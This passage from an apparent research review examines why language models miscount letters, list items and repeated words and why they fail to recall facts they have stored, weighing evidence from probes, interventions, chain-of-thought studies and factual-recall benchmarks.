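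Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which requires the whole output to be correct. A model that gets each of 64 characters right 90% of the time, with independent errors, produces a perfect output in about 0.1% of cases. At 99% per character, it does so in about 53% of cases. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which less strict measures changed at the same points. The results also may not carry over to commercial models. When they trained the small ordinary model on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, it never learned the character tasks, whereas much larger models evidently do learn a good deal of spelling.

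Changing the training text can supply the missing information without a new module. In *StochasTok* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Sims, Foster and colleagues randomly split some tokens into two smaller ones during training, so that "example" sometimes reaches the model as "exam" and "ple". Their default setting makes about 10 splits per 100 tokens. The model is therefore trained on the same word split in different ways, in contexts that show the versions are equivalent.

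The researchers trained models of 50 million weights on web text, with and without random token splitting. They then trained all of them in the same way on six kinds of question about words, such as which of four words contains the most n's, which word is longest, or which ends in "ad". Every model received these questions in ordinary tokens. The models trained with random splits quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, while the others did not, even though their scores on standard language benchmarks were similar. The benefit also appeared in a model of 275 million weights.

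In the most useful comparison, Sims and colleagues took a 50-million-weight model that had finished 30,000 steps of ordinary training and trained it for 2,000 more on the same text. The model could then learn the word questions almost perfectly if the extra steps used random splits, but not if they used ordinary tokens. A similar test on GPT-2, with 7,000 extra steps, also favoured random splitting. Since the control had the same extra training, the gain must come from the splitting. This is good evidence that ordinary tokens leave out information that a small model could use. It is weaker evidence about counting, because a model can find the word with the most n's without producing a number, and because all the models needed further training on the questions.

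### Why writing out the steps helps

A model that writes before it answers can avoid much of the averaging problem. To count the r's in "strawberry", it can write "s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1" and continue to "r 3, y 3". At each step it needs only the next letter and the last number it wrote, and it either repeats that number or adds one. The ten letters give it at least ten passes through its layers instead of one. The text also stores the partial count exactly, as a token such as "2", whereas an attention share such as 0.667 must be distinguished from other values that lie increasingly close together.

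Zhang and colleagues argue that, under ideal assumptions, a transformer that writes out its steps can count perfectly. The written text acts as the running state that a recurrent network has built in. One assumption is that the model executes each step reliably, which real models don't always do.

In a September 2026 preprint, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues scattered 1 to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count the records. They compared answers with and without thinking in 12 models or pairs of models. Without thinking, median accuracy on the shortest passages fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and lengths.

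To find out why, they examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two open-weight models that can answer with or without thinking. Without thinking, certain attention heads spread their attention over most of the records when the model was about to answer. Switching those heads off changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. With thinking, the model listed the records one by one, and heads concentrated on the next record just before the model wrote it down. The internal vectors also separated the counts better with thinking, and a simple classifier could tell from Qwen's vectors how many records had gone by in 98% of cases, up from 46% without thinking.

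Listing the records replaces one difficult estimate with many easy steps, but each step can fail. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of a correct count as (1 − γ)^N, where γ is the chance of an error at each step and N is the number of records. With 20 records, a 1% error rate per step gives 82% accuracy and a 5% rate gives 36%. Records are harder to find in longer passages, and thinking can help less there. For 5 records in 1,000 tokens, thinking raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 36.7% to 100%. In 20,000 tokens, it raised that model's accuracy only from 33.3% to 43.3%, but it raised the accuracy of the larger Gemma-4-26B-A4B from 43.3% to 93.3%.

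Splitting the input is a compromise between making a single estimate and listing every item. *Mechanistic interpretability of large-scale counting in LLMs through a System-2 strategy* (Hasani and others, 2026, cited by Shaffy and colleagues) found that models build up a count across their layers and lose precision when it is large. Counting smaller parts separately and combining the results restored accuracy. The start-token example suggests why this should work. In a group of about six items, the head has to separate 6/7 from 7/8, a gap of 0.018, which is nearly 18 times the gap between the values for 30 and 31 items, and combining the partial counts then takes only ordinary addition.

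Small models may not carry out even the easy steps reliably. When Yehudai and colleagues had the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 reason step by step, its errors still grew severely with sequence length. It lost its place, inserted tokens that were not in the input, and often wrote that it had run code, which it had no way to do.

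## What probes and interventions show when a model counts

When a model writes a wrong count, it may not have computed the right number, or it may represent that number internally and still write another. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to read the model's internal vectors and change them, as they also do for facts that a model has encoded but fails to recall. Several recent studies of open-weight models favour the second explanation. Their evidence is uneven because reading a number from a vector is much easier than showing that the model uses it.

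### What a token's vector reveals about its letters

To count the letters in a word, a model needs the spelling, which tokenization removes from the input. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) probed the language models of the time and concluded that they learn a good deal about the characters in their tokens. The result held for letters at different positions, for common and rare tokens, and for several alphabetic scripts. They suggest two sources for this knowledge. One is that some letters correlate with grammar or meaning, as a final "s" often does with plurals. The other is that tokenizers split text inconsistently, so the same letters appear in different tokens. Sims and colleagues later produced this variation on purpose by splitting tokens at random.

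Knowing that a token contains an "n" is easier than knowing which letter comes fourth. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested knowledge of letter positions in four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights, using single tokens of at least five lowercase letters. Given a few worked examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, and Amber 6.7B spelled 58.9%. All four models wrote the first letter correctly in over 94% of cases and the fifth in over 70%.

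Probes recovered less spelling from the token embeddings than the models could write out. A linear probe failed to extract the letters, so Hiraoka and Inui used a small three-layer network instead. It predicted the first letter with over 80% accuracy for three of the models, but did poorly even on the first letter for Amber. For those three models, its accuracy fell with each later letter.

Hiraoka and Inui then probed the vectors the model uses to predict each letter. The probes' accuracy rose sharply partway through the network, at about 45% of its depth in Llama 3. In three of the four models, this rise came at the layer that attended most strongly to the token being spelled. They conclude that the later layers rebuild the spelling instead of copying it from the embedding.

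The embedding still matters because it is the model's only source of information about which token it has received, so anything the model writes about that token's spelling has to depend on it. The embedding may work partly as an index, with the letters stored in the weights of later layers. The late probes also have an advantage because the earlier letters are already in the text. After "t o", a model with "token" in its prompt can predict "k" more easily, and in the last layers the probe is mostly detecting the letter that the model is about to write.

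Acharya and colleagues did find letters in embeddings with linear probes, but they looked for a word's first, last and most frequent letters, not the letter at every position. The two results are compatible if some facts about spelling are easy to read from embeddings and the model works out the exact letter order in later processing.

### Letter counts that fade before the answer

Datta and colleagues traced the count of a letter from the word to the point where the model answers. For each letter, they collected up to 1,000 words with each possible count, then trained a linear probe on some of the words and tested it on the others. In the early layers of Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe was over 90% accurate at predicting a letter's count within a single token. For the count in the whole word, its accuracy was above 80% at the word's last token but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where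 the model chooses its answer. The model's own answers were close to random guesses.

The prompts name the letter before the word, so the vectors at the word can depend on the question. The probe may be reading a count the model worked out for this prompt, and not just stored spelling. The 80% figure also averages over letters with different baselines. A letter that seldom repeats has only two or three possible counts, so guessing would be right a third to a half of the time.

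To find out what happens to the count, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They measured how much more probable the model's wrong answer was than the right one. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the second-to-last MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5 points, nearly all of the late change. Datta and colleagues describe these parts as suppressing the correct answer.

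The measurement is consistent with the model removing a finished count, but it also has a simpler explanation. The gap between the wrong and right answers can widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the right answer loses none. The gap also had to end above zero, because the researchers selected prompts that the model answered incorrectly. If a model answers "1" to almost everything, the late change may reflect that tendency rather than the removal of a finished count.

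Activation patching gives more direct evidence. Datta and colleagues copied vectors from a run on one word or letter into a run on another and measured how much this restored the preference for the first run's answer. No attention head had a strong, consistent role in carrying the count to the answer. One head in Qwen's last layer reduced the restored preference by 10 to 15%, which supports the idea that, at least in Qwen, some late parts of the model suppress the right answer. But the test used only prompts where the model already favoured the right count, so it is weaker evidence about prompts the model gets wrong.

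Neither larger size nor chat training removed the problem. Models of 7 to 9 billion weights showed the same late pattern as those of 2 to 3 billion. The chat-trained versions mostly alternated between "1" and "2" and reached about 40%.

### Seven models on the same lists

Counting the items in a list avoids the spelling problem and allows a cleaner comparison between models. In their September 2026 preprint, Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven chat models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a list of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items as a single integer. There were five kinds of list: common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words in mixed scripts, and random strings. Each kind had 20 lists at each length.

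The table gives their main results. The second column covers common words, and the third compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, for all five kinds of list. The last column comes from a separate set of 520 lists of common words.

| Model | Correct | Even minus odd lengths | Errors that were too low | Probe right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
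| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | +10 points | 11% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | +40 points | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | +36 points | 75% | 89% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 points | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 points | 99% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 points | 94% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 points | 95% | 95% |

Qwen 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it usually answered 12. It got none of the lists of 15 right and tended to answer 14. OLMo did not reliably favor even numbers and instead gave a few mid-range numbers too often. The models' errors were so distinctive that a set of 40 wrong answers was enough to identify the model 93% of the time, against 14% by chance. A shared limit, such as attention losing precision at large counts, would instead make different models fail in roughly the same way.

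These habits vary within model families. Gemma 2 9B lacked the 27B Gemma model's bias toward even numbers and defaulted to one fixed number for longer lists. The habits also begin before chat training. On common words, Qwen 32B scored 47 points higher on even lengths than on odd ones before chat training, and 77 points higher after it. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo's training text for an explanation of its most frequent wrong answers and found none. How often each number appeared in 50,000 documents did not predict accuracy on lists of eight or more items.

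Having to list the items before giving the total made a large difference for Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo, which were then right in 97 to 100% of cases. These models can therefore carry out a working procedure for counting, even though they don't use it when they answer at once. Reasoning in general was not enough to remove the preference for even numbers, since R1-Distill kept it despite writing out its thinking before it answers.

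Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vector at the answer position to test whether the count was missing when a model answered immediately. The probe was right on 92 to 98% of all 520 lists. The last column of the table gives its accuracy on the lists that the model got wrong, where always naming the most common true length would have scored 11 to 26%. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy was about 7%, roughly what guessing among 13 lengths would give. On lists of 11 common words, the probe was right 85% of the time and Qwen 32B 5%.

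Surprisingly, the wrong number the model wrote was harder to read. A second probe, trained to predict the model's own answers, was right in only 40 to 76% of the errors. Llama writes a number such as 11 as a single token, so its output head derives that number from the same vector the probe reads, yet the probe recovered only 76% of Llama's wrong answers. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks the information.

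### What a successful probe leaves open

Probes have many adjustable weights and can memorize their training examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and check that it does much worse than the probe trained on the real labels. The shuffled labels in the list study serve a similar purpose.

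Datta and colleagues used no control task because, they argued, memorizing cannot help with words absent from the probe's training set. This is reasonable, but related words such as "apple" and "apples" share most of their letters and probably have similar vectors, so a test word may be less new to the probe than it appears. The same concern applies to Hiraoka and Inui's random division of tokens.

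Shuffled labels do not rule out the possibility that the probe is detecting prompt length rather than a count. In the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues give, a list of 5 common words takes up 5 tokens and a list of 11 takes up 11, so the prompt gets longer with each item. A probe that detects prompt length will predict the right number of items even if no part of the model has counted them. This could also explain why the probe did almost as well when the model was wrong as when it was right (95% and 98% for OLMo).

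One way to separate count from length is to apply the probe to random strings, which take several tokens each. The researchers list this transfer test among their controls for Qwen 32B, but the figures for all seven models come only from common words.

They also tested whether the probe had learned a general number scale. They trained it on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It got every one wrong at every layer tested, predicting about 10 each time. When they left out one length between 11 and 14 and trained on all the others, the probe was right on the missing length more than 70% of the time. So it can fill a gap between counts it was trained on but can't extend past the largest one.

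Even a probe that always read the count correctly wouldn't show whether the model uses it. If the count were encoded along a direction that no later component responds to, erasing that direction wouldn't change any of the model's answers.

### Changing the layers where the wrong number appears

In Qwen 32B, the logit lens ranked the right answer above the wrong one in the middle layers but below it near the end. Ait Hou and colleagues gave the model a list of 11 items to count, forced its answer to begin with "1", and examined the next digit. At the end of the network, "2" had a probability of 88.5% and the correct "1" had 11.1%. Most of the change towards the wrong digit came from a late MLP.

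They therefore multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reversed it and halved its size. In an early trial on eight errors, this corrected six. Across all 102 errors that Qwen 32B made on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words, it corrected about 20% when the researchers chose the layer using one half of the errors and tested it on the other. The figure was 25% for Qwen 14B and 5.5% for Gemma 27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of error. An early trial on eight of Gemma's errors had also given a much higher rate, about 69%.

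In Qwen, the change fixed 84 wrong answers but also broke 182 right ones. Rescaling the MLP by other amounts raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. These results suggest that the MLP shifts the balance between competing numbers, sometimes toward the right answer and sometimes away from it. If it only covered up a finished answer, weakening it should reveal that answer without breaking so many others.

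A different intervention changed the vector itself. The researchers took the average vector for lists of the true length, subtracted the average for lists of the length the model had given, and added a multiple of the difference. At best, this corrected 28 to 43% of the errors in the two Qwen models and Gemma. But when they pushed Gemma away from answers it had got right, its accuracy on a sample of them fell from 100% to 35%. These vectors clearly influence the answer, but the method is not a usable repair because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

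Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, makes a stronger claim about a simpler task, concluding that MLPs near the end of the network overwrite a correct count. The model has to say how often a word is repeated in the prompt. For "apple" written ten times with spaces between, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, correctly answered 10. Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to these late MLPs and found that the models finally committed to it at about 85 to 93% of the network's depth.

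The details don't fully support the word "overwrite", because the responsible MLP contributes to the wrong answer but removing it doesn't uncover the right one. In Llama 1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before this MLP and 8 after it, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. For a list of 10, then, the highest-scoring number was already wrong before the MLP. Setting the MLP's output to zero left the answer at 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11. It changed the answer from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15, and from a correct 8 to 7 for the list of 8.

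The evidence from Llama 3B is better. Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP with its average output over lists of ten different words. The model then gave 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 repetitions, so three answers were right and three were off by one. A nearly correct count therefore seems to have been available without that MLP. However, the replacement came from lists of ten items, so it may have drawn the answers towards ten.

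Small changes to the prompt also changed the answer. Llama 3B and Qwen 1.5B gave the correct count of ten when commas separated the words. Llama 1B did not, but it answered correctly when the repeated item was "1" or "0" instead of a word. The errors therefore probably come from a learned response to rows of repeated words, since a general inability to count to ten would also affect the other formats.

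The claim that the correct count was present throughout rests on linear probes with an R² above 0.99 in most layers of the Llama models. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. But each set of probes used only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. Each repetition added one token to the prompt, so the probes could not distinguish the count from the prompt's length.

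When the list contained nine apples and one banana in the middle, Qwen 3B still answered 10, the length of the list. It doesn't simply report length, because it answered 0 when every item was a banana. Qwen 7B answered 8 for the mixed list, which is neither the length nor the right count. A right answer on ten identical words is therefore weak evidence that a model has counted them.

### A count that the model uses

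Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a case in which a model counts successfully. Text files often break lines at a fixed width, and a model continuing such a text has to predict where each break falls. To do so, it needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

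"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" reports that a language model counts the characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of its tokens. The vectors for successive character counts lie along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Certain attention heads rotate this curve so that the model can compare its current position with the line's width and estimate the remaining room. Later components combine this estimate with the length of the next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word will not fit.

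The researchers confirmed parts of this account by changing the internal vectors and observing the effect on the predicted line break. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count and cause the model to make errors. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the count than a probe alone would provide, because the account specifies what the count is for and the interventions test it. The work also shows that the model has stored how many characters its tokens contain, since the input contains only token numbers.

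In this task, the model only has to choose between a line break and another word, whereas a direct question would require it to write the count. Ordinary text also contains many wrapped lines to learn from, and far fewer letter counts.

### Whether the output head can read the count

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, a single-author preprint from May, Garcia (2026) argues that counting errors arise when the model writes the number. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B has to say how many cats a short passage mentions, with other animals as distractions. The output head scores each digit by taking the dot product of the model's final vector and that digit's row of weights. If the count lies along a direction perpendicular to all the digit rows, it adds nothing to their scores, so the model cannot write the count it has computed.

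Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Garcia trained probes to read the count and compared the probes' directions with the rows for number tokens. The average cosine, ignoring its sign, was 0.016, and no layer exceeded 0.032.

Such low values are normal in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Garcia accepts that the count direction is no better aligned than a random one (p = 0.79) and treats this as the explanation for the errors. But the low cosine alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Later layers can also turn a count from an early layer into a form that the output head can read.

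In reply, Garcia compares the count direction with the direction that predicts the model's next token. The next-token direction had a cosine of 0.115 with the output head, about three times as high as the count direction's in the same test. Information that reaches the output can therefore be better aligned with the head than the count is. But this is a weak comparison, because a direction that predicts the next token is almost certain to resemble the weights that select it.

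Two of the preprint's own results are evidence against the explanation. On more natural prompts, such as a short scene in a park, Qwen3-8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time even though the cosine was 0.015, which is the same lack of alignment. When Garcia later retrained the model until it counted well, the cosine at the early layer where the count was easiest to read did not rise, going from 0.0089 to 0.0070.

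The R² above 0.99 is also weaker evidence that the model holds the count than it seems. The main probe used the average of the vectors where the passage mentions the animals, so the experimenter had already found the items, which is a large part of the task. The model isn't given that average when it answers. The probe also reached an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, which may mean that the passages contain simple clues to the count. A separate probe at the last token of the prompt provides fairer evidence. Its output rounded to the right count in 96% of cases, but this was at layer 2 of 36, so the same clues could explain its accuracy.

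Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the output head for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 weights. This raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among these digits, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model could write freely. Garcia attributes the drop to the model starting its answer with something other than a digit, and accuracy rose to 59.2% when the written answer was restricted to digits. The retrained rows can thus translate some internal information into the right digit, but they don't make the model count correctly in ordinary use.

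Retraining attention worked much better. Garcia added small trainable matrices, totaling 7.67 million weights, to two of the matrices in every attention part. When the model wrote its answers freely, accuracy averaged 83.1% over five runs trained on a mixture of counting and addition. Three runs trained only on counting items in passages reached 94.5 to 97.0%. Garcia concludes that the original attention weights fail to carry the count to the place where the model answers.

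A further test makes that conclusion doubtful. Retraining only the MLPs gave 96.0%, while retraining the same two attention matrices as before gave 63.5%. Garcia attributes the MLP result to a general gain in capacity and still regards attention as the source of the fault. Each figure comes from a single run, which is too little to settle the matter, especially as the attention result was over 30 points lower than in the earlier runs on the same task. In any case, training on counting examples can teach a model a procedure it lacked, so the improvement doesn't establish that the original model already held the right count.

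## Tests of factual recall

If a model can't correctly answer which city Dante was born in, its weights may not contain the fact, or they may contain it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Early studies mostly favoured the first explanation, mainly because models do badly on rare facts.

### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how rare a fact was by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the matched documents in a manual check contained anything relevant to the question.

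People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, so frequent mention of a fact helps cause right answers. They estimated from the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes that matching people on rare facts would take over 10^18 weights, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM has.

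Mallen, Asai and colleagues (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about a subject. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models gained mainly on popular subjects. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights beat GPT-3 on the questions about the least popular subjects when its prompt included a retrieved Wikipedia passage.

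The tests would count a fact as missing if the model had stored it but the bare question failed to bring it out. They therefore can't establish both groups' interpretation, that the results show a limit on what models memorize. The retraining experiment doesn't separate failed storage from failed recall either, because removing documents takes away both the fact and varied examples from which the model might have learned to produce it.

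### Accuracy on difficult questions

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a common test of what models can answer from their weights alone. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, on which GPT-4o and Claude scored under 50% at the time. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides a corrected set of 1,000 questions, which models have to answer without tools. In the corrected set, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people and 19% are numbers, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

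*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, was right on this set 20.6% of the time without thinking and 27.9% with it. According to Epoch AI, the questions were originally chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, and a later filter kept some that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score on such a set is useful for comparing models but is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

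Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, has results for models released in 2026 from a different test, AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions in six domains. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 index points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 14. Index points aren't percentages of correct answers, so these scores can't be compared with the SimpleQA Verified figures.

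### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also produce a fact when asked in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with facts about invented people, which could not have been in a model's earlier training data. They trained GPT-3 further on three sets of 30 facts, with each fact worded in 30 ways. One set always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third gave each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The researchers then asked the model new questions about the first two sets.

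| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The model failed completely on the reversed questions. Given a description from the name-first set, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama models failed in the same way. Yet a model can easily reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the failure lies in what the model learned from training, not in its ability to draw the inference.

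The test on real people is harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it named the child in at least one of ten attempts for 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. The two percentages have different bases, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent.

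The researchers call this evidence tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4's training text contained. The test also can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of rarity, because the reversed question starts from an obscure person and PopQA had shown that models do worse on questions about obscure subjects. The invented facts avoid this problem because all the names were equally new.

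Later work shows that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. These results suggest that ordinary training leaves out something that other training can supply. They don't show whether a commercial model that fails on a reversed question hasn't stored the answer or can't retrieve it.

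### Separating stored facts from recalled ones

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel tried to measure the two kinds of failure separately. They used only written answers, so they could test closed models, which studies that use probes to look for answers that a model doesn't write down cannot do.

Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and wrote questions about them. It looked for names, dates and other items that the preceding text determined but didn't give away. Further steps used Google Search to discard questions with more than one right answer. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

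One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Its ten questions fall into three groups:

- Two test whether the fact is encoded. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and has to continue it, or it receives the same text followed by a question. These passages have a median length of 100 words.
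- Four test recall without the passage. Two ask directly for the bassist, in different wordings, and two reverse the question and ask for the band.
- Four repeat the recall questions in multiple-choice form, with four options.

Each model answered every question eight times, with and without thinking. A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, excluding answers that the grader could mark neither right nor wrong, such as refusals. A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. A fact is known if the model passes all four recall questions.

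All 13 models date from 2025. The table shows how the facts divide for six of them. It leaves out facts that were not encoded but became known with thinking, which make up at most 1% of the facts for each of these six models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Not encoded or known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
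| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% without thinking, and 11 to 12% even with it. By this measure, most of the facts that the strongest models fail to produce are in their weights. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the bottleneck, and that making models larger helps them store more facts but doesn't necessarily help them recall those facts.

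The figures for the Gemma models don't fit the second part of that conclusion very well, because the larger models could directly recall a larger share of the facts they had encoded. The share was about 6% for the 1-billion-weight model, 24% for the 4-billion model, 37% for the 12-billion model and 47% for the 27-billion model. The larger models had more recall failures mainly because they had encoded many more facts.

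### How much the definitions explain

The rule for encoding is much more lenient than the rule for knowledge. Suppose that a model has a fixed chance of passing each question, that the questions are independent, and that the passage makes no difference at all. The two rules still produce very different totals:

| Chance of passing each question | Encoded (either of two) | Known (all four) |
|---|---|---|
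| 96% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 65.6% |
| 89% | 98.8% | 62.7% |

If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, the rules alone would yield 99% encoded and 66% known, which is close to the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. But questions about the same fact are not independent, and if a model always passed or failed them together, both totals would be 90%. The true effect of the rules lies between these two cases.

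GPT-5's results suggest that requiring success on both direct and reversed questions makes recall look considerably worse than testing either direction alone. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reversed questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, close to the roughly 61% expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other.

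Counting the reversed questions has a further problem. The answer to both encoding tasks is Bobby Paterson, as it is for the direct questions. Neither task requires the model to produce "Love and Money", so a model that fails a reversed question may never have stored the link from bassist to band. Counting only the direct questions, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts, about half the share under the full rule. Even then, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes both of two questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each item would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and both 81% of the time.

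Calderon and colleagues checked that their results don't depend on the pass mark by raising it from half to 99%, so that in practice every gradable answer had to be right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures became more common. The models are therefore unlikely to have passed the encoding tasks through a few lucky answers. But the higher pass mark doesn't remove the difference between "either of two" and "all four". A fairer test would compare one encoding task, in which a question follows the passage, with the same question on its own.

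The test is also open to doubt because a model might guess the missing item from the passage. The text about Love and Money gives the band's city, founding year and other members. A model that had stored nothing about the band would be unlikely to produce "Bobby Paterson", but other answers are easier to guess. If a passage identifies a film as Italian and gives its year, only a few festivals are likely to have hosted the premiere. The researchers instructed the selecting model to avoid items that a reader could guess, and Gemma 3 1B, which received the same passages, encoded only 14% of the facts. However, larger models store more facts about the world and would also guess better.

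Passages about events after a model's training could measure how often it guesses correctly, since it can't have stored those facts. But even if GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it had not stored, a result of 95% would still mean that it had stored at least 90%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the strongest models store most of these facts. The claim that a quarter to a third are stored but can't be recalled is less reliable, because it depends heavily on the counting rule. Both claims apply only to facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training.

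#### Rare facts again

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues take the larger second gap to mean that most rare facts are stored and that the remaining difficulty is retrieving them.

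The objection applies to this comparison too. In the table of invented pass rates, lowering the chance per question from 96% to 89% reduces the encoded share by only 1 point but the known share by 22 points. A modest disadvantage for rare facts, the same in all tasks, could therefore produce a small gap in the encoded share and a large gap in the known share. The comparison between rare and popular facts within the recall test is fair, since the same rule applies to both, and it confirms that rare facts are harder to recall. The objection also doesn't affect the encoding rate of 94.5%, which goes against the older view for a model of this size.

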